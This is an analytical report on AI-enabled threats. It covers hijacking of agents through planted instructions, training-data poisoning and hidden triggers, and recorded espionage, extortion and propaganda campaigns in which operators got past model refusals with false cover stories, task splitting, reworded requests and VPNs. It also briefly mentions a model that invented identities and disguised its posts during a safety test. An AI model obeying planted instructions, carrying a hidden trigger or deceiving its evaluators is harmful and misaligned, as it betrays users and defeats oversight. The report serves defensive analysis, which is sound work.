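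These results may overstate the danger, because the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording someone's blood pressure while booking a tutor. A model that performs such an action might still refuse to send a password to a stranger. Kurakin and colleagues reply that harmless steps can add up to an attack. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are each routine, but together amount to ransomware. The researchers also switched off the defences Google runs outside the model, and did not test any Claude or GPT models.

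### Agents in government and its suppliers

Hijacking suits espionage because emails cost almost nothing to send, and a foreign intelligence service can keep sending them until one works. The service needs to find out what an agent reads and which tools it has, which the competition's participants largely knew from the start. Intelligence services are better at that kind of research than most criminals.

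*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by Australia's cyber security centre and five agencies from the US, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in defence and critical infrastructure, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". This suggests that some organisations are not following the advice.

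The guidance describes a hypothetical agent that approves purchases and writes to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives it broad access to payments, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions through it, then changes contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, which delays detection.

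Attackers may find it easier to reach a ministry through a contractor's agent than through the ministry's own. Coding agents read material from public repositories, and Dziemian and colleagues describe harmful actions such as adding a backdoor to software the agent was supposed to fix. Coding agents were the hardest of the competition's three kinds to hijack, but 2.5% of attempts succeeded. If a contractor delivered software with such a backdoor to a government, the attacker would gain access without attacking the government's network.

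Criminals have started to show interest in hijacking AI agents. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are also developing hijacking tools. Constantin (2026) describes in *AI agent security* how four research teams hijacked commercial agents, including Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, within ten days in July.

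### Better models or tighter limits

Developers can train a model to resist planted instructions, and the organisation using it can limit what the agent reads and does. Training has helped. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collection of successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro.

Training makes hijacking less likely but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a ministry's agents read 5,000 outside messages a day, one in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and 0.5% of those instructions work. The ministry can expect about nine hijackings a year. A model ten times as resistant would reduce that to about one, which might be acceptable for an agent that books meeting rooms but not for one that handles state secrets. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes an NCSC official who advises that if the remaining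 risk is unacceptable for a system, it may be a poor use of a language model.

Limits on what an agent can do work even when the model is fooled. If the ministry's agents had no way to send anything outside the building, an attacker could not steal a file directly through any of the nine hijackings. The ministry could also have one agent read outside messages and another handle secret files, with no free text passing between them. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes Argus, a system that checks an agent's requests to the operating system, not the wording of the text the agent reads.

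Limits on an agent's powers leave some risk, because the agent needs some powers to be useful. An email assistant has to be able to mark messages as read, and the attacker in the contract example needed nothing more. A check on the agent's actions can't easily catch an action that the user often wants. Even an agent with no tools can give its user a false summary. A person could approve each important step, but they would need to check the action itself rather than the agent's report, because a hijacked agent may leave the action out.

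The deployment view favours both vetting users and restricting what each agent may do. Vetting does nothing to stop hijacking, but restrictions are the most dependable protection available. Training models to resist hijacking is still worthwhile, because a hijacked agent could do harm within its permissions. Kurakin and colleagues and Dziemian and colleagues both conclude that organisations shouldn't rely on the model's resistance alone.

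### Tampering during training

An attacker can also tamper with a model before anyone uses it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. A subverted model might have a political slant, a backdoor (a hidden trigger that switches on harmful behaviour), or a secret loyalty, meaning that it works towards the attacker's goals without needing a trigger. Unlike accidental misalignment, all of these are deliberate.

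Hidden triggers already exist. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train R1. The text let users get past the model's safeguards. The practical gain was small, because DeepSeek's models already gave way to common jailbreaks, but one person had altered a leading model's behaviour without access to the company.

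In a controlled experiment, Anthropic researchers found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. If 250 are always enough, training on more data doesn't make a model harder to attack, as it would if an attacker had to supply a fixed share of the data. In a collection of a billion documents, the attacker would need to supply only one in four million. The result may not hold for today's frontier models, which are far larger than any in the experiment.

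Filtering training data may not stop poisoning attacks. Banerjee and Aarne cite an attack called Phantom Transfer, in which an AI judge failed to remove the poisoned examples even when given a full description of the attack. But that attack targets post-training data, which outsiders usually can't reach. Someone who poisons public web pages can't control whether the developer's filters remove the text or what the model learns from it.

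The cases Banerjee and Aarne fear most are hypothetical. In one, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of a leading coding agent, which then adds subtle flaws whenever it detects that it is working on American software. In another, a military drone works normally until it detects a certain marking, then fails to engage the target. Both attacks rely on a hidden trigger, which is technically feasible today, but a state would also have to get the poisoned data into the right model and keep the trigger hidden during testing.

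Secret loyalties are more speculative. Banerjee and Aarne consider them the most serious long-term threat, but judge that current models lack the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to scheme for an attacker. Mythos 5 invented identities and disguised its earlier posts during UK AISI's test, which suggests that some of the necessary abilities already exist. But nobody had trained it to serve an attacker, and it used deception to pursue its assigned task.

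Banerjee and Aarne think that states are the most likely to attempt such tampering, followed by insiders and terrorist groups, and that ordinary criminals have easier ways to make money. They recommend securing developers' systems, auditing training data and examining finished models. They also want the US government to pay security companies to try to poison frontier models as a test. Because a trigger can stay dormant throughout an examination, they recommend treating every model as possibly compromised, monitoring it in use and blocking harmful actions.

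This last measure also helps against hijacking, since an agent that can't send files outside can't leak them directly, whether the instruction came from an email or from its training. It helps least with coding agents, because their job is to write code and a deliberate flaw can look like an ordinary mistake.

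## What recorded cyberattacks show

Recorded attacks provide the best evidence of how real attackers get a model's help and what they gain from it. Tests of models can't establish either. If an attacker lied about the purpose of the work, stronger refusals would have helped only if the model could recognise the lie. If the model helped with work that was plainly criminal, its refusals failed. If the attacker used a stolen account, the checks on who may use the model also failed. It also matters how much the model's help added to what the attacker could already do.

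### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

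The operators built a program around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and connected it to ordinary open-source hacking tools such as network scanners and password crackers. A person entered a target, and the program divided the attack into small jobs for separate copies of Claude. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in. A human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Inside a network, Claude collected passwords, tried them on other systems, copied databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value.

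The operators got past Claude's refusals by falsely claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and to be testing their clients' defences. Each job looked harmless by itself, and the copy of Claude that did it had no access to the rest of the plan. Narayanan and Kapoor had described this problem.

However, deception explains why the model scanned networks and tried passwords better than it explains why the model sorted data by its value to a spy. Testers do the first two all the time, but they have little reason to sort a client's data this way. A model that was better at noticing when a task didn't fit the cover story might have stopped before sorting the data, so weak alignment probably played some part.

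Anthropic detected the campaign because the attack went on for so long. It then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation and banning accounts as it found them. By then the group had broken into several networks. Anthropic also found signs that the group had passed its access on to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the networks.

### How much work Claude did

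Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. If a model does 90% of the work that people would otherwise do, the same staff can run ten times as many operations. At 80% they can run five times as many, and at 50% only twice as many. The share therefore matters more than Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* suggests in calling the case significant whether Claude did 50% or 90%.

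Claude's mistakes reduced the benefit. It often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. If checking took another 10% of the original workload, a tenfold gain would shrink to fivefold. The estimate may also leave out work that Anthropic couldn't observe, such as building the program that assigned Claude its tasks.

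State hackers have automated parts of their work for years, so comparing Claude with people typing every command overstates the uplift. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks "trivial" but was alarmed that the AI had largely coordinated them. On either view, the group gained more in speed and scale than in new methods of attack.

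### Doubts about the evidence

Many security researchers distrusted Anthropic's account, mainly because it contained no indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other organisations can use to check whether the same attacker has been in their networks. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* contrasts Anthropic's account with a report from the security company Volexity the month before. Volexity also concluded that a suspected Chinese group was using language models, but it published indicators.

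MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, includes the campaign under the entry *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*. But every technique in the entry cites the same source, so the entry is not independent confirmation. The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded that China does not support hacking, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*.

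Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reports that the researcher Daniel Card called the announcement a "marketing stunt". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Anthropic could have had such a motive, but the case reflects poorly on closed models, because the spies used Anthropic's own hosted product with its safeguards on.

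TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group found the story implausible. He refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. GAO's covert tests the following spring made the attackers' success less surprising, because common techniques worked on all four platforms. Anthropic was also describing a group that had succeeded, so its account would not include anyone Claude had turned away.

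The security researcher known as The Grugq asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. In CAISI's tests that September, DeepSeek's V3.1 was nearly as good at hacking exercises as Anthropic's Opus 4, so the group could have used a Chinese model without an American company watching. The group may have preferred Claude Code because it was a ready-made agent, but Anthropic's report doesn't explain the choice.

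### A Russian-linked group that rebuilt its malware

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes GTG-20006, a Russian-linked operation that it considers consistent with public reporting on the state hacking group Midnight Blizzard. The operators targeted military, diplomatic and defence organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* says the campaign "hit" more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic's count includes some that the group had only scouted or planned to attack.

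The group's confirmed thefts include more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa, a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, and emails from at least eight organisations, one of them a national prosecutor's office. The group also broke into companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests to its own servers to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

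The group used AI agents to check whether security products had started to detect its malware. When one did, the agents modified the malware until it went undetected again, then placed it on a server ready for use. If defenders took ten days to recognise each new version and the group then needed 20 days to build a replacement, its malware would go undetected a third of the time. If agents could build the replacement in one day, that would rise to 91%. Faster rebuilding helps mainly against detection that recognises known files. Defenders who look for suspicious behaviour, such as a program copying an entire mailbox, would be less affected, and Anthropic says only that attackers can "in theory" now outpace traditional detection.

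Anthropic doesn't explain how the group got past Claude's refusals. The operators may have posed as antivirus testers, who also disguise malware, or Claude may have helped without a cover story. We therefore can't tell from this case whether better refusals would have stopped them. Midnight Blizzard was already highly capable, and its operators seem to have gained mostly time, since agents also registered their web domains, sent phishing emails and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

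### ShinyHunters and the stolen keys

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several suspected affiliates of the group using Claude. One downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left in the code.

During several break-ins, the affiliates also stole the victims' API keys, which let software use an AI model at the key owner's expense. Over about three weeks, they used one of these keys to break into a French retail chain, probe an identity platform and continue an attack on a nonprofit. One affiliate also used it to develop an online shop for stolen payment cards.

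A stolen key gives a criminal free computing, and the attack appears in the provider's records as the key owner's activity. Monitoring is supposed to catch such thefts, but three weeks can be too slow. One of the affiliates' attacks went from a single stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

The failure included Claude carrying out the work, not just the affiliates' access to it. Anthropic again doesn't say whether the affiliates deceived the model. The operators often gave it a general goal, such as finding valuable data with a stolen password, and left the details to the model. In one attack, AI agents did nearly all the work of extracting login tokens for more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

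AI probably helped the affiliates more than it helped the Russian group, because the affiliates often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from. But ShinyHunters had carried out large thefts before, and the affiliates used well-known methods, including phishing and stolen passwords. Claude let the affiliates exploit unfamiliar systems faster and attack more of them.

The report covers three other hacking groups in similar detail.

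| Group | Access to Claude | Main use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-10007: Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Accounts that Anthropic later banned | Finding unknown flaws in security and network products | About 50 organisations targeted; over a dozen possible new flaws found in one month |
| GTG-50020: a Russian-speaking criminal | Their own keys, then stolen ones | Breaking into AI companies | About 30 companies attacked in four days |
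| GTG-50029: a lone French-speaking hacktivist | Stolen keys | Attacking European parties, media and think tanks | Access to the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets |

The hacktivist's case is the strongest example of AI increasing what one person can do. With Claude's help, they developed an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in the website software WordPress and used it on at least four sites. They also built a search engine for looking up people linked to a political movement and filled it with tens of millions of stolen records. The undergraduates' case shows why possible new flaws should not be counted as successful attacks. They used AI to scout foreign governments but concentrated their hands-on break-ins on targets in China.

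GTG-50020 stole the keys by agent hijacking. It planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed the keys it held. Researchers have mostly studied this technique in competitions and simulations, but this is a recorded case of criminal use.

### No recorded attacks with Fable or Mythos

All the hackers in the September report used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic says it found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which have stronger safeguards against hacking. This could mean the safeguards work, but there are other explanations.

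The simplest explanation for Mythos is that Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. The criminal actor GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed each time. Criminals evidently want stronger models, and access restrictions kept at least this one out.

That explanation doesn't apply to Fable, which has been publicly available since June. Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking abilities is better evidence that the safeguards work than the absence of recorded attacks is, because it shows that someone tried and was stopped. FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak for Fable is further evidence that they work.

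Fable may be absent largely because it was available for less than three months of the period the report covers, December 2025 to August 2026. Attackers with a working set-up on Opus also had little reason to switch. If each of the five hacking groups had a one in five chance of using Fable, there would still be a 33% chance that none of them did.

Anthropic may also have missed some misuse or recorded it under another model. A hacker who successfully posed as a defender would appear in its records as a defender. Fable passes high-risk requests to Opus 4.8, so Anthropic might count an attack that began on Fable as misuse of Opus. Anthropic doesn't say how it classifies such cases.

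The safeguards probably explain part of Fable's clean record, but five cases over a few months are too few to tell how much. Even if the safeguards stopped every attack on Fable, the same company's older models were still capable enough to be used for espionage and extortion.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic warns that the September cases "aren't typical misuse". *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines more ordinary abuse, using 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classifies 13,873 observed actions using MITRE's catalogue.

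Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About two-thirds worked on malware, and a similar share worked on disguising files or code. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading between machines inside a network. The highly automated break-ins that make the news were therefore a small part of the abuse in the sample.

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score, based on who the user seemed to be, how much the model contributed and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think this suggests that AI is helping attackers do more sophisticated work, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

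A fairly modest improvement in detection could account for the whole increase in the riskier share of Anthropic's bans. If the true mix of attackers stayed the same but Anthropic became about two and a half times as likely to identify a riskier account relative to a low-risk one, that share would rise from 33% to about 56%. More of the later accounts used Claude for work that normally happens after a break-in, which suggests a real change, but those shifts were much smaller. For example, looking up account names inside a network became 8.9% more common, and better detection could have affected that figure too.

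The score doesn't measure actual damage. Its parts are added together, so an account can score highly for building working malware even if nobody ever used it. The study also doesn't show how common misuse is, because Guru and colleagues included only banned accounts for which they had enough detail and don't say how many more were banned.

Attackers' technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of their risk score (0.28), so people with little skill sometimes used Claude for dangerous work. This supports the idea that models help unskilled attackers, but Anthropic judged both skill and risk itself, and there was no comparison group of attackers working without AI.

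### JadePuffer

In July 2026, news spread of a ransomware attack that AI had supposedly carried out without human help. The story comes from one report, *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), by the security company Sysdig. Sysdig considers it the first documented extortion attack driven from start to finish by a language model, and calls the operator JadePuffer.

The attack began with a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. The flaw lets anyone run code on a server that hosts Langflow. The AI agent searched the server for passwords, AI keys and cryptocurrency wallets. It then logged in to a separate database server with full administrator rights, encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals and left a ransom note.

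Sysdig has fairly good evidence that a model was in control. After one failed login, the attacker identified the cause and sent a working 15-line fix within 31 seconds. It also acted on ordinary written text that somebody had planted on the target, which a conventional scanner would have ignored. Many of the more than 600 separate pieces of code it sent had comments explaining the purpose of each step, though comments alone would prove little because a person can paste in code that a model wrote.

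That planted text suggests the Langflow server was a trap for attackers. Clark also mentions that a stolen file was saved inside a "jail" and logged, but doesn't call the server a trap. A trap would explain how Sysdig could record so much. Clark says the database server belonged to a real victim, but reconstructs the attack on it from code captured on the Langflow server. No government agency or independent authority has confirmed the incident, according to the security company Brandefense.

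The human operator did more in the JadePuffer attack than the first headlines implied. Clark later clarified that a person set up the infrastructure, obtained the initial credentials and chose the victim, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. Sysdig had originally reported that it did not know where the database password came from. Even so, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, a scholarly paper, cites JadePuffer as a ransomware operation "performed entirely by an LLM".

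This also affects the estimate of uplift, because a person had already solved one of the hardest parts. Someone with the administrator password to a database on the open internet can encrypt it with a short script. The agent then ruined the extortion by failing to save the encryption key or send it anywhere. It displayed the key only once, so the victim couldn't have recovered the data even by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programming guides, but it also belongs to an active wallet. Clark couldn't tell whether the model had made it up or the operator had supplied it.

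Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks the operator was an amateur (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). If he is right, AI helped an unskilled person destroy data, but not make money from the attack.

*JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the operator returned to the same Langflow server later in July, this time with purpose-built ransomware. The ransomware targeted about 180 file types, including trained AI models, which can cost $75,000 to $500,000 each to rebuild. Its encryption method let the operator keep a working decryption key. Clark found no evidence of data theft in either attack.

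The JadePuffer case doesn't show how well model refusals work, because Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions or configuration and doesn't identify the model. The operator could have deceived a hosted model, used a stolen key or run an open-weight model with its refusals removed, and each of these would require a different safeguard.

### What providers and investigators can each observe

An AI provider can read an attacker's requests but may not know what happened on the victim's network. Security companies can examine the damage, but they usually can't see the requests or tell which model received them. Few cases have evidence from both sides, which would be the most convincing.

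GTG-20006 comes closest to independent confirmation. Anthropic says Microsoft published its own report in July 2026 on the method the group used to attack hotel guests. That report supports the account of the attack, though not necessarily of the AI's part in it. For several of its 2026 cases, Anthropic also published indicators of compromise, which are traces of an attack that defenders can check for in their own networks. This addresses the main complaint about its GTG-1002 report, which was that it lacked such indicators.

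Investigators are also starting to find such attacks without a provider's help. In November 2026, Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* described a ransomware attack carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. It was the first hybrid attack that Baciu's team at the security company Bitdefender had investigated. This may be because such attacks were still uncommon, or because investigators had trouble recognising them.

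Everyone who publishes these cases stands to benefit from them. Anthropic looks responsible when it catches spies, and its reports of serious misuse also advertise how powerful its models are. Its statement that Fable and Mythos were free of malicious hacking reflects well on its newest products. But Anthropic also admitted that criminals had used Claude for weeks with a customer's stolen key, which is bad publicity. Sysdig, Expel and Bitdefender sell protection against attacks like the ones they describe.

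*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* reviews abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and finds that attackers mostly use models to speed up their existing work, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Agreement between competitors is more persuasive than any single report, and the finding fits most of the cases here. It also means that models have so far mainly helped attackers handle more targets and work faster, an effect that is hard to measure from a handful of selected cases.

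None of the three companies can monitor downloaded models, so their reports can't show whether people misuse these models more than hosted ones. Attackers have also been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since November. If American providers report fewer attacks in 2027, their safeguards may be working, or attackers may have moved to models nobody monitors.

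## What recorded propaganda campaigns show

Investigators can usually tell whether a cyberattacker got in, but hardly anyone measures whether propaganda changes what people think or do. Most models will write propaganda, and campaigns that use them produce more of it. It is less clear whether the extra output changes minds, because most recorded campaigns reached few real people, while chatbots have substantially changed opinions in experiments.

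### Whether models will write it

*Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) tested eight models for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, with contributions from the AI security company Enkrypt AI. An automated system sent each model prompts meant to produce misinformation, harmful content such as criminal plans, or toxic language. Some prompts made the request directly, while others hid it in a simple code, used another language, built up to it over several messages or used a jailbreak. A model's score is the percentage of prompts that led to a reply breaking the rules.

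| Model | Misinformation | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.75% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 0.25% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.25% | 3.75% |
| Mistral Medium | 47.25% | 11.78% |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.75% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.25% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.25% | 30.5% |
| Huihui AI's model with refusals removed | 80% | 74.5% |

Qwen and Gemini resisted nearly all the prompts for harmful content but produced misinformation most of the time. Their developers had evidently put much more effort into preventing crime than into preventing false political claims. The model with its refusals removed scored only about six points worse than DeepSeek-R1 on misinformation, which suggests that R1 had few such refusals to lose. (The study didn't test the same model before and after, so it can't show how much difference the removal made.)

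Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resisted better than non-Western models, but Google's Gemini did almost as badly as DeepSeek-R1. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia's conclusion that Western models resist better is therefore too broad.

The scores combine attacks of very different strength. Direct requests succeeded 12% of the time and single-message jailbreaks 48%, so a propagandist who knows some jailbreaks would succeed more often than the averages suggest. The scores also don't measure whether anyone would believe the replies. All the models date from 2025 and their developers have since released newer ones, so the ranking may have changed. Newer chatbots still comply with some harmful requests, though. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an Atlantic article on tests before the November elections, in which several chatbots produced realistic photos of a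 man stuffing ballots into a mailbox.

Another test found similar differences between models without jailbreaks. *SocialHarmBench* (Pandey, Le and colleagues, 2025) contains 585 requests for help causing political and social harm, such as designing a poster campaign that equates dissent with treason. Claude Sonnet 4 fulfilled about 5% of the propaganda requests, GPT-4o 20% and the small open-weight model Mistral-7B 59%. When the researchers also used attacks, Mistral-7B's rate rose to as much as 97–98%.

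Pandey and colleagues deliberately left out requests that could be either innocent or malicious. This makes the test easier to grade, but much real propaganda starts with such requests. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes Chinese operators who had ChatGPT write short comments and comic strips about data centres raising electricity prices. They based some of this on real reporting by a regional newspaper. An American campaigner could send the same request, but these operators posed as ordinary Americans when they posted the results. They also asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, which a marketing firm might also want.

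### What refusals changed

In October 2025, a ChatGPT user asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026), which links the user to Chinese law enforcement. About two weeks later, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report that clearly described the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

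Claude's refusals also tended to change campaigns rather than stop them. The influence section of Anthropic's September report describes a Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. Claude identified one document as material for political defamation and refused some requests, so the operator negotiated milder wording and kept building. In a campaign linked to Russian state media, Claude marked some claims as unverified, and the operator told it to remove the warnings.

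A Russian operator in the Central African Republic wanted Claude to name real individuals as militants so that the security forces would act against them. Claude refused, which may have mattered a great deal to the few people it would have named. The operator used anonymous sources instead, and the propaganda continued.

These cases suggest that refusals work best against requests that are plainly vicious, such as threats and personal attacks. ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory attacks on the Chinese dissident Li Ying, but it wrote comments on electricity prices for the same operators. Better alignment could lead models to refuse more requests, but it can't easily stop them from writing comments that would be acceptable coming from somebody else.

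### VPNs and local models

OpenAI doesn't allow access to its models from China or Russia, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran. Operators from all three countries got around these rules with VPNs, which disguise a user's location. The Iranians also registered with foreign phone numbers. In Bangladesh, one man producing fake news rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Country blocks and bans at most slowed these operators down.

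China's security services seem to prefer models that American companies can't stop them from using. The user who asked about Takaichi also had ChatGPT edit reports on what Chinese officials called "cyber special operations". According to these reports, one province had 300 people working on influence operations, and its teams had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on their own computers. OpenAI couldn't confirm this, but says the operations appear to have focused on locally run open-weight models, especially Chinese ones. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) quotes OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo calling the effort "industrialized".

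The operators behind the data-centre campaign nevertheless used ChatGPT to criticise American AI. OpenAI says it can't determine why. They revealed a good deal by doing so, including a report on how they built convincing Facebook accounts and avoided detection. The "special operations" user revealed more than 100 tactics, from filing false complaints against dissidents' accounts to forging American court documents. Monitoring a hosted model can therefore expose a campaign even when refusals and bans don't stop it, but investigators can't use this method on a campaign that runs entirely on local models.

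Western governments may want to use such models too. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia warn that anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals, but they also recommend that Western defence and intelligence agencies do this for their own influence operations.

### Whether AI raises output

The best evidence on output comes from DC Weekly, a fake American news site in a Russian influence operation. Until September 2023, it mostly copied articles from other outlets, such as RT and The Gateway Pundit, and replaced their names with its own. It then began using an OpenAI model to rewrite stories with a political slant. Researchers could date the change because some articles accidentally included parts of the instructions to the model, such as a note that the text favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively.

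Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, analysed 22,889 of the site's articles from before and after the change. Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had dropped in the two months before the change, so they used the busier period before that drop as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. AI might not explain the whole rise, because other things may have changed at the site at the same time.

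The site also seemed to cover more subjects. For each article, the researchers estimated the share *p* devoted to each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*.

An article scores zero if it covers only one topic, and scores higher the more topics it covers and the more evenly it covers them. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures the mix within each article, so it doesn't directly show that the site as a whole covered more topics. The site also began rewriting stories from mainstream outlets, whose original wording would not have suited its politics, and this is better evidence that its coverage broadened.

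The articles were about as persuasive after the change as before it. Wack and colleagues showed 880 American adults articles about Ukraine, chosen at random from ten published before the change and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim, with no significant difference between them. An older experiment that Stanford HAI summarises found that articles written by GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as real foreign propaganda.

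Publishing 2.4 times as many equally persuasive articles gives a site 2.4 times the influence only if its readership grows as much. Wack and colleagues didn't measure readership. They think the rewritten articles served mainly to make DC Weekly look real, so that it could spread carefully invented stories about Ukraine. One such story, that President Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread widely and reached members of Congress. AI helped produce the articles published around these stories, but Wack and colleagues don't attribute the invented stories themselves to AI.

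Anthropic's cases suggest that AI can save propagandists a lot of work. A French advertising agency used one Claude account to supply about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite slants for different audiences. The Bangladeshi operator wrote a program that produced 15 headlines, three false stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and another that scheduled videos on YouTube.

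For comparison, *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people in 2016 to publish almost 1,000 items a week. The agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, while most of the French firm's articles drew little observable engagement. Platforms have become better at removing fake accounts since 2016, and Anthropic says it caught the French network early. Still, the comparison shows that a campaign can avoid most of the work of writing and still not gain an audience.

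Some operators gained more from AI's help with administration and programming than from the propaganda it wrote. The Turkish company used Claude to build software that managed about 1,000 fake accounts and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Iranian state bodies had Claude write manuals and campaign plans. The Russian operator in the Central African Republic had it draft employment contracts requiring loyalty to Russia and asked it which staff to dismiss.

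### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised before joining OpenAI. *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020) proposed it as a way to compare campaigns using evidence that outside researchers can observe. Its six categories are based on how far a campaign's material spreads between communities and platforms and into the mainstream media. The highest category involves a policy response or a call for violence. None of the campaigns that the two companies rated in the 2026 reports discussed here got beyond Category Four.

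| Category | How far the material spread | Campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Chinese posts on US data centres and tariffs; Kenyan posts praising a minister |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one | The French agency's fake news sites; the Malaysian election platform; a network linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms | Posts linked to Rybar, a Russian network; a fake Russian-run think tank; three Iranian state operations; Bangladeshi fake news; an operation linked to UAE officials |
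| Four | Mainstream media | A Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic; articles planted on African and Argentinian news sites |

OpenAI placed two Chinese campaigns from the June report in Category One. One criticised data centres, and the other attacked American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected the second campaign to accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked. Most of the posts OpenAI found drew little or no engagement. The campaign against Takaichi, which OpenAI didn't rate, also drew little attention. When OpenAI checked, none of the campaign's YouTube videos had more than four views, and its most viewed cartoon on the art site Pixiv had 108.

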